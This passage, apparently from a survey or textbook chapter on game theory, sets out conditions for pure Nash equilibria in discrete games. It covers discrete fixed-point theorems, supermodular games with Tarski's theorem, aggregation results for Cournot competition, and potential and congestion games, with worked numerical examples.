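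This argument compares only corners of the same simplex, so *A vector labeling method for solving discrete zero point and complementarity problems* (van der Laan, Talman and Yang, 2007) imposes the condition only on points that share a simplex in a chosen triangulation. This makes a large difference in games. In the plane, a triangulation cuts each unit square along one diagonal, so the condition does not apply to the pair of corners at the ends of the other diagonal.

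Matching Pennies still fails because one player reverses direction along each diagonal. Sagratella's first game, with best responses $x = 9 - y$ and $y = x$, has the same pattern in the square where both players choose 4 or 5.

Cournot competition satisfies the weaker condition. In *Solving Discrete Systems of Nonlinear Equations*, van der Laan, Talman and Yang (2009) consider firms that sell whole units at a price of $a - bQ$, where $Q$ is total output and $b > 0$. Firm $i$ has cost $c_i q_i + \tfrac12 d_i q_i^2$.

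> If $b + d_i \ge 0$ for every firm, this game has a pure equilibrium.

The firms can have different costs, unlike in the symmetric results of the previous section, and marginal cost may even fall slightly as output rises. To find firm $i$'s best whole output, take its best real output, round it to the nearest integer, and replace a negative result with 0. Leaving aside that lower limit, the firm's displacement before rounding is

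$$\frac{a - c_i}{2b + d_i} - \left[\frac{b}{2b+d_i}\,Q + \frac{b + d_i}{2b+d_i}\,q_i\right].$$

The proof uses a triangulation in which any two corners of a simplex differ by at most 1 in each firm's output and by at most 1 in total output. Because the two weights in the bracket are non-negative and add up to 1, the bracket changes by at most 1 between two such corners. The rounded displacement also changes by at most 1, and the lower limit at zero does not affect this. A whole number cannot go from positive to negative in a change of at most 1, so no firm reverses direction within a simplex.

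For example, suppose two firms have no costs and the price is $9 - 2Q$, where $Q$ is their total output. A firm's best response is 2 if its rival produces 0 or 1, 1 if its rival produces 2 or 3, and 0 if its rival produces more. At $(1,1)$ both firms want to produce more, and at $(2,2)$ both want to produce less, so Iimura's original condition fails. If we divide the square containing these profiles along the diagonal from $(1,2)$ to $(2,1)$, they are in different triangles. The endpoints of this diagonal are the two equilibria.

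The main theorem in the 2009 paper has an even weaker hypothesis. Within a simplex, it excludes only the case in which the same coordinate has the largest absolute displacement at two corners but with opposite signs. It also requires that the largest displacement on the boundary not point out of the domain.

Brouwer's theorem is no longer enough under this condition. For example, the displacements at the three corners of a triangle could be $(2,-1,-1)$, $(-1,2,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,2)$. They satisfy the condition and average to zero at the triangle's centre, but none of them is zero. Van der Laan and colleagues instead label each integer point with the coordinate in which its displacement is largest and the sign of the displacement in that coordinate. From any interior point, the labels determine a path through neighbouring simplices. The path never enters a simplex twice and cannot leave the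 domain, so it must end, and it can end only at a point with zero displacement.

*A New Constructive Proof to the Existence of an Integer Zero Point* (Dang and Zhong, 2009) uses a similar path for direction-preserving maps. Methods of this kind find an exact fixed point for these maps, but only approximate ones for continuous maps.

### Theorems for sets of any shape

Sato and Kawasaki (2007), in *Discrete fixed point theorems and their application to Nash equilibrium*, dispense with convexity of the set. They need only a finite set with a partial order, which may have holes. Their theorem has two assumptions about a set-valued map $f$:

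- Some point $x^0$ has an image $x^1$ in $f(x^0)$ that is at least as high as $x^0$.
- Whenever $y$ is in $f(x)$ and lies above $x$, some point of $f(y)$ is at least as high as $y$.

The proof builds a sequence from $x^1$, in which each new point $x^{k+1}$ belongs to $f(x^k)$ and is at least as high as $x^k$. The set is finite, so the sequence cannot rise forever. At some stage the next point is the same as the current one, which is therefore fixed. For a single-valued map on a grid in the plane, direction preservation involves comparing a point with its eight neighbours, while Sato and Kawasaki's condition involves comparing it only with its own image.

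In a game, the condition holds if higher strategies by the rivals never lower a player's best responses, where each player's strategies may be numbered in either direction. Here is one of their examples:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 9 |
| Row 2 | 5, 4 | 7, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Row 3 | 8, 7 | 6, 8 | 3, 6 |

The best rows against columns 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 2, and the best columns against rows 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 3 and 2. If we reverse the order of the columns, each player's best response never falls as the other player's strategy rises. The lowest profile is then row 1 with column 3. The best responses to it are row 2 and column 3, which are also best responses to each other and so form a Nash equilibrium. Iimura's condition fails in this game because the best responses are unique but not constant.

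Each approach covers some games that the other does not. With three or more Cournot firms, at least two must number their outputs in the same direction, and each of those two produces less when the other produces more. Renumbering therefore cannot make all the best responses rise, but the theorem of van der Laan and colleagues still applies. Sato and Kawasaki's theorem, on the other hand, lets best responses jump by any amount. Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which also relies on monotonicity, allows infinite sets but requires the order to be a complete lattice.

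*Necessity and Sufficiency for the Existence of a Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium* (Takeshita and Kawasaki, 2012) generalises the result to partially monotone games. A game is partially monotone, and so has a pure equilibrium, if each player has a subset of strategies, with at least two for some player, such that selected best responses stay within these subsets and rise under some ordering of them. For two players this condition is also almost necessary, because a game with a pure equilibrium is partially monotone unless that equilibrium is a best response only to itself.

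The near-converse is less informative than it sounds, because the definition comes close to restating that an equilibrium exists. If the equilibrium row is also a best response to some other column, then that row and the two columns satisfy the definition, since monotonicity always holds for a player with only one row. Takeshita and Kawasaki show that the near-converse fails for three players, using an example in which each player has two strategies.

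### Contraction theorems

None of the theorems so far guarantees a unique equilibrium. A third family does, by limiting which players respond to which. Kawasaki (2018), in *Discrete fixed point theorems for contraction mappings and pure-strategy equilibria*, starts from a 1986 theorem of Robert for maps on yes-or-no vectors and extends it to integer intervals. For games it gives the following:

If the players can be numbered so that each has a best response that depends only on the choices of lower-numbered players, the game has a pure equilibrium. If best responses are also unique, so is the equilibrium.

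Player 1's best response is then constant, which fixes player 2's, and so on through player $n$. If every player repeatedly plays the selected best response to the previous profile, an $n$-player game reaches equilibrium within $n$ rounds from any starting point. The earlier item-packing game is an example, because the column player always prefers the first item.

In 2005 Shih and Dong proved a local version, also for yes-or-no vectors. One player depends on another at a given profile if the first player's best response would change when the second switched. If these dependences form no closed chain at any profile, there is exactly one fixed point. The dependences may differ between profiles.

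Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 each choose 0 or 1. Player 3 always wants 1. If player 3 chooses 1, player 2 wants 0 and player 1 wants to match player 2. If player 3 chooses 0, player 1 wants 0 and player 2 wants to match player 1. Players 1 and 2 each sometimes respond to the other, so no numbering of the players satisfies the earlier theorem. But they never both do so at the same profile, and $(0,0,1)$ is the only equilibrium. Kawasaki also gives a three-player example, with more strategies, in which no player's best response is constant.

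For two players the local version adds nothing, because it holds only if one player's best response is constant. Richard's 2008 extension to integer intervals is less strict. For two players with unique best responses, it rules out any unit square in which each player's preferred side depends on the other's choice. For example, if player 1's best responses to 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1, and player 2's are 0, 0 and 1, no such square exists, and $(0,0)$ is the only equilibrium. The condition excludes squares that resemble Matching Pennies, which can prevent an equilibrium, and squares in which both players want to coordinate, which can create several equilibria.

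### Checking the conditions from payoffs

These theorems all concern the best-response map, which may be hard to compute. When marginal payoffs decrease, one can often work with payoffs instead. As before, let $D(z; r)$ be a player's gain from moving from $z$ to $z+1$ when the rivals play $r$. Iimura's condition holds exactly when no such gain is positive against one rival profile and negative against an adjacent one. A gain that changes sign must therefore equal zero at some rival profile in between, which for most payoffs would happen only by coincidence.

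For two players, the weaker condition used for Cournot competition follows from a pair of inequalities for each player:

$$D(z; r+1) \le D(z; r) \le D(z-1; r+1).$$

The first inequality ensures that the player's highest best response never rises when the rival adds a unit, and the second ensures that it falls by at most one. The second is inequality $(*)$ from the previous section. With linear demand and quadratic costs, its two sides differ by $b + d_i$, which gives the condition $b + d_i \ge 0$.

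If the payoffs come as a table instead of a formula, testing these conditions rarely saves work. *An Algorithm for Determining a Class of Two-Person Games* (Sato and Ito, 2009) tests whether an $m \times n$ game is partially monotone by examining small subgames, which takes a number of steps proportional to $m^2n^2$. Marking the best responses in every row and column finds all the pure equilibria in a number of steps proportional to $mn$. A game with 100 strategies per player has 10,000 cells but about 24.5 million two-by-two subgames.

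Sato and Ito leave open whether there is a similar test for Iimura's class. For two players with a fixed order of strategies, it is enough to compare the best responses to neighbouring strategies, but this again requires finding the best responses first. Sato and Kawasaki note one practical advantage of their own condition, that each player can check their own payoff table privately. If both players report that their tables are monotone, they know, without disclosing their best responses, that a pure equilibrium exists.

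## Best responses that rise or fall with rivals' choices

Sato and Kawasaki's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium when best responses rise with the rivals' strategies, but applying it requires finding the best responses first. An older theory guarantees a pure equilibrium from conditions on payoffs. It also works when a strategy consists of several numbers, and it identifies a lowest and a highest equilibrium.

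### Lattices and increasing differences

A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements $x$ and $y$ have a least upper bound $x \vee y$, their join, and a greatest lower bound $x \wedge y$, their meet. For vectors ordered coordinate by coordinate, the join takes the larger number in each coordinate and the meet takes the smaller. For example, $(2,5)$ and $(4,1)$ have join $(4,5)$ and meet $(2,1)$. Any set of numbers, including the integers from 0 to $m$, is a lattice, and so is any product of such sets.

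A sublattice is a subset that contains the join and meet of any two of its members. The larger and the smaller of two integers are both integers, so the integer points of a sublattice of $\mathbb{R}^n$ also form a sublattice, although it may be empty.

The theory places two conditions on each player's payoff $u(x, r)$, where $x$ is the player's own strategy and $r$ lists the rivals' strategies:

- *Supermodularity.* For all $x$, $y$ and $r$, $u(x \vee y, r) + u(x \wedge y, r) \ge u(x, r) + u(y, r)$.
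- *Increasing differences.* If $x' \ge x$ and $r' \ge r$, then $u(x', r') - u(x, r') \ge u(x', r) - u(x, r)$.

Supermodularity means that raising one of a player's variables never reduces the gain from raising another. If a strategy is a single number, the condition holds automatically, because the join and meet of $x$ and $y$ are $x$ and $y$ themselves. Increasing differences means that a player's gain from raising their strategy does not fall when others raise theirs.

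### Tarski's theorem

> *Tarski's theorem (finite case).* Let $L$ be a non-empty finite lattice, and let $f$ map $L$ to itself so that $x \le y$ implies $f(x) \le f(y)$. Then $f$ has a least and a greatest fixed point.

The meet of all the elements of $L$ is its lowest element, $\bot$. Then $\bot \le f(\bot)$, and applying $f$ to both sides repeatedly gives

$$\bot \le f(\bot) \le f(f(\bot)) \le \dots$$

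As in Sato and Kawasaki's proof, the sequence cannot rise forever, so it reaches a fixed point. If $z$ is any other fixed point, then $\bot \le z$, so $f(\bot) \le f(z) = z$, and the whole sequence stays at or below $z$. It therefore reaches the least fixed point. Starting from the highest element gives the greatest fixed point.

### Games with rising best responses

In *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, Kukushkin (2005) credits Donald Topkis with bringing Tarski's theorem into game theory in 1979. Xavier Vives, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the approach in 1990.

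> *Theorem of Topkis, Vives, and Milgrom and Roberts (finite case).* If every strategy set is a non-empty finite lattice, and every payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy and has increasing differences, the game has a least and a greatest pure equilibrium.

Games of this kind are known as supermodular games. The proof first shows that best responses rise, and then applies Tarski's theorem.

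1. Let $r \le r'$, let $x$ be a best response to $r$, and let $y$ be a best response to $r'$. Then $u(x,r) \ge u(x \wedge y, r)$. Supermodularity gives $u(x \vee y, r) \ge u(y, r)$, and increasing differences gives $u(x \vee y, r') \ge u(y, r')$. So $x \vee y$ is also a best response to $r'$.
2. Similarly, $x \wedge y$ is a best response to $r$. Otherwise $u(x,r) > u(x \wedge y, r)$, and the same argument with strict inequalities gives $u(x \vee y, r') > u(y, r')$, which is impossible.
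3. With $r = r'$, these two facts show that the best responses to $r$ form a sublattice, so they include a least and a greatest. With $r < r'$, they show that neither the least nor the greatest best response falls when the rivals move up.
4. Let $f$ send each profile to the profile of least best responses. By Tarski's theorem, $f$ has a least fixed point $e$, which is an equilibrium. At any other equilibrium $e'$, the least best responses are at most $e'$, so the sequence that starts from the bottom never passes $e'$. Hence $e \le e'$. Greatest best responses give the greatest equilibrium in the same way.

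None of this requires convex strategy sets or quasi-concave payoffs. The payoff $s_i r + h(s_i)$, for example, has increasing differences for any function $h$. Suppose two players each choose 0, 1 or 2, with $h(0) = 0$, $h(1) = -3$ and $h(2) = -2$. The payoffs from 0, 1 and 2 are 0, −3 and −2 against a rival who chooses 0, and 0, −1 and 2 against a rival who chooses 2. In both cases they fall and then rise, so they are not quasi-concave, but the game still has two pure equilibria, $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$.

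When each strategy is a single number, restricting players to a grid also preserves the existence of a pure equilibrium, because payoffs with increasing differences on an interval have them on any finite set of points from it. In Example A, by contrast, existence depended on whether the number of steps was even.

For infinite strategy sets, *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) requires each set to be a complete lattice, meaning that every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. It also requires payoffs to be bounded above, to be continuous in the rivals' strategies, and never to drop suddenly in the limit as the player's own strategy changes.

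In 1994 Lin Zhou proved that the equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice. *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* (2015) notes that they need not form a sublattice of the strategy profiles. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1. Players 1 and 2 are indifferent among all outcomes, and player 3 gets $s_3(2s_1s_2 - 1)$, so player 3 prefers 1 if both others choose 1 and prefers 0 otherwise. The equilibria are $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The join of $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ among the strategy profiles is $(1,1,0)$, which is not an equilibrium, and the lowest equilibrium above both is $(1,1,1)$.

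### A price game in whole units

Let two firms choose prices $p$ and $q$ from the integers 0 to 10. The firm that charges $p$ sells $10 - 2p + q$ units at no cost, so its payoff is $p(10 - 2p + q)$. Raising its price from $p$ to $p+1$ gains it

$$(p+1)(8 - 2p + q) - p(10 - 2p + q) = 8 - 4p + q,$$

which increases with $q$, so the game is supermodular. The firm wants to keep raising its price for as long as this gain is positive:

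| Rival's price | 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 to 7 | 8 | 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses | 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 |

The least best responses lead from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$ and then to $(3,3)$, where they stop. The greatest best responses lead from $(10,10)$ to $(5,5)$ and then to $(4,4)$, where they stop too. The least equilibrium is therefore $(3,3)$ and the greatest is $(4,4)$, and the game has no others. If the firms could charge any real price from 0 to 10, the best response to $q$ would be $(10+q)/4$, and in the only equilibrium both firms would charge $10/3$.

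Both firms prefer the higher equilibrium, where each earns 24 instead of 21. In any supermodular game where players benefit when their rivals choose higher strategies, every player does at least as well at the greatest equilibrium as at any other. If a player there switched to their strategy from a lower equilibrium, they would earn at least as much as they did in that equilibrium, because their rivals' strategies are now higher. Their strategy at the greatest equilibrium is a best response, so it earns at least as much as switching would.

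Iimura's fixed-point theorem also covers this game, but only because of the ties at 0, 4 and 8. If each unit costs 0.1 to make, the ties disappear and Iimura's condition fails. The differences still increase, and $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$ are still equilibria.

The method is fast when players have few strategies. If $n$ players choose integers from 0 to $m$, each round before the last raises at least one player's strategy by at least 1, so strategies change in at most $nm$ rounds. If the sequences starting from the lowest and highest strategies end at the same point, the equilibrium is unique.

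The two sequences also show how the equilibria respond to outside changes. If demand rises to $12 - 2p + q$, every best response rises or stays the same, and so do the least and greatest equilibria, which are now both $(4,4)$.

### Rankings instead of differences

Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks their strategies, but increasing differences depends on the sizes of the gains. Suppose that moving from 0 to 1 gains a player 3 when the rival plays 0 and 1 when the rival plays 1. The gain falls, so increasing differences fails, yet the player always prefers 1. Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, reviews conditions from 1994 by Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon that avoid this problem. In their usual form they are:

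- *Single crossing.* If moving up from $x$ to $x'$ helps a player against $r$, it also helps against every higher $r'$. If it does no harm against $r$, it does no harm against any higher $r'$.
- *Quasisupermodularity.* If $u(x, r) \ge u(x \wedge y, r)$, then $u(x \vee y, r) \ge u(y, r)$, and the same holds with both inequalities strict.

> *Ordinal version (Milgrom and Shannon).* A game has a least and a greatest pure equilibrium if every strategy set is a non-empty finite lattice and each player's payoff is quasisupermodular in their own strategy and satisfies single crossing.

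The proof above also applies here, because Steps 1 and 2 use only the signs of the gains, not their relative sizes, and the two ordinal conditions give the implications used in those steps.

### Two players with falling best responses

A player often wants to choose less when rivals choose more. For example, a firm in a crowded market usually cuts its output when the others expand. Tarski's theorem covers only order-preserving maps, so it does not apply to this case. The analogous claim for order-reversing maps is false, since the map that swaps 0 and 1 reverses the order and has no fixed point.

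If each of two players' best responses falls as the other's strategy rises, reversing the order of one player's strategies makes both best responses rise, as in Sato and Kawasaki's three-by-three example. Vives noted in 1990 that Tarski's theorem then implies that an equilibrium exists.

In Cournot competition between two firms, this allows costs of any shape. If the price is $a - bQ$ and $b > 0$, each unit the rival adds lowers the gain from one more unit by $b$, whatever the cost function. Suppose the price is $9 - 2Q$, as in an example in the previous section, but a firm now pays a setup cost of 5.5 if it produces anything. Against a rival that makes one unit, the profits from making 0, 1 and 2 units are 0, −0.5 and 0.5, so they are not single-peaked. The best output is 2 units against a rival that makes 0 or 1, and 0 units against a rival that makes more. The pure equilibria are $(0,2)$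 and $(2,0)$.

One of these is the least equilibrium in the reversed order, and the other is the greatest. The greatest equilibrium is therefore best for one firm and worst for the other, unlike in the price game.

### Three or more players

Suppose that in a three-player game, the best responses of any two players either both rise or both fall with the other's choice. Reversing the order of one player's strategies switches the direction for the two pairs that include that player. Such reversals can therefore make every best response rise if best responses fall in exactly two pairs, but not if they fall in one pair or in all three, as they do for the Cournot firms in the previous section.

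An equilibrium still exists if each player responds only to the total of the others' choices:

> *Aggregation theorem.* Let finitely many players choose from finite sets of non-negative integers. If each player $i$ has a best response $r_i(t)$ that depends only on the sum $t$ of the others' strategies and never rises as $t$ rises, the game has a pure equilibrium.

William Novshek published the first result of this kind in 1985, for Cournot firms that can choose any output in an interval. Kukushkin doubts that Novshek's argument amounts to a proof, but modified it in 1994 into a rigorous one that also works for discrete strategies. Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006) used a different method in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* to show that an equilibrium exists in Cournot competition with indivisible output. According to Harks and Klimm's *Equilibria in a class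 of aggregative location games* (2015), the 2006 theorem allows any compact set of non-negative numbers as a strategy set, and best responses that either rise or fall with the sum of rivals' choices.

The argument uses a function that Zhen Huang had devised in a 2002 thesis for another purpose. For finite strategy sets it takes a simple form. Let $N_i(k)$ be the number of totals $t$ for which $r_i(t) \ge k$. Since $r_i$ never rises, these totals are $0, 1, \dots, N_i(k) - 1$. (If gaps in the strategy sets make some totals impossible, assign $r_i$ any values there that keep it from rising.) Now define

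$$P(x) = -\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j + \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{x_i} \Big(N_i(k) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

Raising $x_i$ from $k-1$ to $k$ changes $P$ by $N_i(k) - \tfrac12 - t$. This is positive if $r_i(t) \ge k$ and negative otherwise. So as $x_i$ increases, $P$ rises until $x_i = r_i(t)$ and falls after that. There are finitely many profiles, so one of them maximises $P$. At that profile every player must choose $r_i(t)$, so the profile is an equilibrium.

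Because each switch to $r_i(t)$ raises $P$, players who take turns switching also reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps. If they all switch at once, they may never reach one. When a third firm is added to the previous section's example with no costs and the price $9 - 2Q$, a firm's best output is 2 units if the others make less than 2 in total, 1 if they make 2 or 3, and 0 if they make 4 or more. Starting from $(0,0,0)$, firms that respond simultaneously move to $(2,2,2)$ and then back to $(0,0,0)$. Firms that respond in turn go through $(2,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,1,1)$ to the equilibrium $(1,1,1)$.

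Each player has to stick to one rule for breaking ties. Kukushkin gives a three-player game that meets the theorem's conditions and has an equilibrium, but in which players can cycle if they switch between equally good responses.

### When the sum is not enough

The total can be weighted. Kukushkin shows that player $i$ may respond to $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} x_j$ as long as $\alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{ji}$ for every pair, and some of the weights may be negative. In one of the paper's examples, owners of neighbouring car parks decide how much lighting to install. Light spills over between sites, so each owner needs less when the neighbours provide more. The weights depend mainly on distance, which is the same in both directions.

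Without this reciprocity, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Here is another of Kukushkin's examples, with payoffs added. Three firms decide whether to build a plant. Firm 1's plant would have capacity 1, firm 2's capacity 2 and firm 3's capacity 3, so $x_i$ is either 0 or $i$. The payoffs are

$$u_1 = x_1(2.5 - x_2 - x_3), \qquad u_2 = x_2(0.5 - x_1), \qquad u_3 = x_3(1.5 - x_1 - x_2).$$

Every best response falls as rivals build more, but firm 2 ignores firm 3 even though firm 3 responds to firm 2. Firm 1 builds exactly when firm 3 does not, firm 2 exactly when firm 1 does not, and firm 3 exactly when firm 2 does not. Following these responses once around the three firms reverses the starting decision three times, so no combination of build decisions is an equilibrium. If firm 2 also responded to firm 3, with payoff $x_2(0.5 - x_1 - x_3)$, the aggregation theorem would apply, and firm 3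 building alone would be an equilibrium.

The total must also be a single number. If strategies are vectors, their sum can reveal what each rival chose. Kukushkin's 2015 paper gives a three-player game of this type with falling best responses and no equilibrium. Some other summaries, such as the smallest of the rivals' choices, can also be used in place of the total.

Harks and Klimm study a case in which no single total is enough. Each firm has a licence to sell in one market only, and chooses both the market and a quantity from an interval. The strategy set is not convex, and the total that matters to a firm depends on the market it picks. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists under four conditions:

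- Payoffs are continuous.
- A firm never gains when rivals sell more in its market.
- A firm's marginal payoff falls when its own quantity or the market total rises and neither falls.
- A firm has no preference between its available markets except for how much the rivals sell there.

The proof first holds every firm's market fixed and uses Kakutani's theorem to show that there are quantities no firm wants to change. If some firm would still gain by switching markets, it moves to its best market and quantity, and the quantities adjust again. Harks and Klimm show that a list built from the market totals always falls in dictionary order, so the moves must stop. With two firms, the last of the four conditions is unnecessary.

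### Budgets and other links between variables

When a strategy has several coordinates, constraints that link them can prevent the feasible set from being a lattice. Suppose player 1 can afford at most one of projects A and B. A plan is a pair $(a,b)$, where each coordinate is 1 if the player funds that project and 0 otherwise, so the constraint is $a + b \le 1$. The plans $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are feasible, but their join $(1,1)$ is not.

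Let player 2 choose $t$ from 0 and 1, with payoffs

$$u_1 = a + 2bt, \qquad u_2 = t(2a - 1).$$

Both payoffs are supermodular and have increasing differences, but there is no pure equilibrium. If $t = 0$, player 1 funds A, and player 2 then wants $t = 1$. If $t = 1$, player 1 funds B, and player 2 then wants $t = 0$. If player 1 could afford both projects, funding both would be an equilibrium with $t = 1$.

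The lot-sizing game's constraint $x \le My$, which links output to setups, does not cause this trouble. If two plans satisfy it, so do their join and meet, because a larger $y$ only loosens the limit on $x$. More generally, a linear constraint preserves the lattice if it involves exactly two variables and their coefficients have opposite signs.

A budget with two variables takes this form if we reverse the order of one of them. The payoff conditions must then hold in the new order, but they fail in the project game whichever way we order player 2's choices. With three or more variables, at least two are still ordered the same way after any reversal, so the constraint still rules out some joins or meets.

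A budget set does contain the meet of any two of its plans, because spending less is always possible. Kukushkin's 2015 paper gives a condition under which best responses still rise on such a set, but describes it as much more demanding than the usual ones. The condition essentially allows a player's payoff to increase only along one fixed path of plans.

The same distinction applies to shared constraints. *Generalization of Zhou fixed point theorem* (2024) extends Topkis's theorem to games in which the feasible profiles form a sublattice. A rule that no firm may charge more than 2 above its rival produces a sublattice, but a cap on the sum of the two prices generally does not.

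## Games with a potential function

In a potential game, one function of the whole strategy profile tracks every player's incentives. When a player changes strategy alone, the change in the function equals that player's gain or loss. Any profile that maximises this function is a pure equilibrium, whatever the shape of the strategy sets. Unlike the theorems in the previous section, this result doesn't depend on whether best responses rise or fall. Robert Rosenthal found a large class of such games in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definitions in 1996.

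### Exact, ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials

Suppose player $i$ alone switches strategy. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the change in that player's payoff and $\Delta P$ the change in a function $P$ of the profile. The following conditions must hold for every player and every such switch:

| Type of potential | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\Delta P = \Delta u_i$ |
| Ordinal | $\Delta P > 0$ exactly when $\Delta u_i > 0$ |
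| Generalised ordinal | $\Delta P > 0$ whenever $\Delta u_i > 0$ |

Each condition implies the ones below it. A game has an exact potential $P$ if and only if every payoff has the form $u_i(s) = P(s) + d_i(s_{-i})$, where $d_i$ does not depend on player $i$'s strategy. If we add a term $h_i(s_i)$, such as a set-up cost, to player $i$'s payoff, the game still has an exact potential, $P(s) + h_i(s_i)$.

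Cournot competition with a constant unit cost $c$ has an ordinal potential for any demand curve, as long as every firm makes at least one unit. Firm $i$ earns $q_i(p(Q) - c)$, where $p(Q)$ is the price at total output $Q$. The function

$$P = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n\,(p(Q) - c)$$

is firm $i$'s profit multiplied by its rivals' outputs. The multiplier is positive and does not depend on $q_i$, so $P$ rises exactly when the firm's profit does.

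A generalised ordinal potential may change when a player moves between equally good strategies. This makes a difference in the following game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (Top, Left), the row player gains by moving to Bottom, the column player then gains by moving to Right, and the row player then gains by moving back to Top. The column player is then indifferent about moving back to Left. If we give the four profiles the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in this order, we get a generalised ordinal potential. No ordinal potential exists, because it would have to rise on each of the first three moves and stay the same on the fourth, which returns to (Top, Left).

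### Maximising the potential

> *Maximiser theorem.* If a profile maximises a generalised ordinal potential, it is a pure equilibrium.

A strategy profile that maximizes the potential function $P$ is a Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited a player would raise $P$ above its maximum. The proof uses neither convexity nor a fixed-point theorem.

$P$ has a maximum if the strategy sets are finite, or if they are compact and $P$ is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never drops suddenly in the limit. An exact potential is continuous if the payoffs are, because we can write it as a finite sum of payoff differences. So any game with an exact potential, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a pure equilibrium. For example, if both players in the circle game of Example C want to match each other, $-\|p-q\|^2$ is an exact potential, and every pair with $p = q$ is an equilibrium,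 even though the circle has a hole.

Both requirements matter even in a one-player game, where the player's payoff is a potential. A player who can choose any integer and wants the largest possible one has no best choice. A player who chooses $s$ from $[0,1]$ and gets $s$ if $s < 1$ but 0 if $s = 1$ also has no best choice.

### Testing for an exact potential

Take two players and two strategies for each, and hold everyone else's strategy fixed. Let the first player switch, then the second, then let the first switch back, and then the second. If an exact potential exists, the movers' gains must add up to zero, because $P$ returns to its starting value. Monderer and Shapley proved that this is also sufficient: if the gains add up to zero around every cycle of this kind, the game has an exact potential. Luckraz (2026), in *Characterizing Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative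 Games*, gives a proof for finite games, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile $z$. Let the players switch one at a time from $z$ to $s$, and let $P(s)$ be the sum of the movers' gains.
2. Exchanging two consecutive switches replaces two sides of a four-move cycle with the other two. The gains around the cycle add up to zero, so the order of the switches does not affect $P(s)$.
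3. Let player $i$ switch last. Only the final gain, $u_i(s) - u_i(z_i, s_{-i})$, then depends on $s_i$. A change in $s_i$ therefore changes $P$ by exactly as much as it changes $u_i$.

In Matching Pennies, each of the four moves in the cycle raises the mover's payoff by 2. The gains total 8 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential. It has no generalised ordinal potential either, because the function would have to rise with each move and still return to its starting value.

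If two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$, and the only term in each payoff that involves both numbers is a multiple of $xy$, the test requires that multiple to be the same in both payoffs. Sagratella's integer game without an equilibrium fails the test because one payoff contains $-xy$ and the other $+xy$.

A finite game has a generalised ordinal potential exactly when no sequence of profitable changes by one player at a time returns to its starting profile. For the weaker kinds of potential, checking only cycles of four moves is not enough. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) constructs a generalised ordinal potential $P$ by letting $P(s)$ be the number of profiles from which such a sequence leads to $s$. If a profitable change leads from $s$ to $t$, every profile that leads to $s$ also leads to $t$, and so does $s$ itself, so $P$ rises.

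Players in a game with a potential function reach an equilibrium by making any profitable changes, one at a time, until none remain. The function in the previous section's aggregation theorem guarantees less, because it rises when a player switches to the selected best response but can fall when a player makes some other profitable change.

### Congestion games

In Rosenthal's congestion games, each player chooses a set of resources from a list of permitted sets. The resources might be roads, and the permitted sets the routes from a driver's home to work. If $k$ players use resource $e$, each of them gets $v_e(k)$ from it, which is negative if the resource causes delay. A player's payoff is the sum over the resources they use. With $n_e(s)$ for the number of players who use $e$, the function

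$$P(s) = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{n_e(s)} v_e(k)$$

is an exact potential. A player who leaves a resource with $n$ users gives up $v_e(n)$, which is also the last term in that resource's sum. A player who joins a resource with $n$ users gets $v_e(n+1)$, which is the term that the move adds.

Suppose three drivers each choose road A or road B. If $k$ drivers use a road, each has a delay of $k$ minutes on A or $2k$ minutes on B. With three, two, one or no drivers on A, the potential is −6, −5, −7 or −12, respectively. It is highest with two drivers on A and one on B, where everyone's delay is 2 minutes. A driver who moved from A to B would have a delay of 4 minutes, and one who moved from B to A would have a delay of 3.

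The argument holds for any $v_e$, so a resource may become more attractive as more players use it. It also holds for any list of permitted sets. A strategy here is a list of yes-or-no decisions about which resources to use, and the rules can allow any combinations of these decisions.

### Players who use several units

Hemmecke, Onn and Weismantel (2009), in *Nash-equilibria and N-fold integer programming*, extend Rosenthal's result to players who can use any whole number of units of each resource. Every player has bounds and linear constraints of their own, and linear constraints can also link the players' choices. If the players together use $y_j$ units of resource $j$, a provider incurs the cost $c_j(y_j)$. Each player pays the amount by which their own use raises the provider's costs. With $x^i_j$ for player $i$'s use of resource $j$, this charge is

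$$\sum_j \big[c_j(y_j) - c_j(y_j - x^i_j)\big].$$

> *Theorem of Hemmecke, Onn and Weismantel.* If at least one profile satisfies all the constraints, then some feasible profile is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can reduce their charge by switching alone to a strategy that keeps the profile feasible.

The second term in the brackets depends only on the other players' use. The negative of the provider's total cost is therefore an exact potential, so a feasible profile with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium. Hemmecke and colleagues assume that costs increase with use, but existence does not require this because bounded integer choices leave only finitely many profiles.

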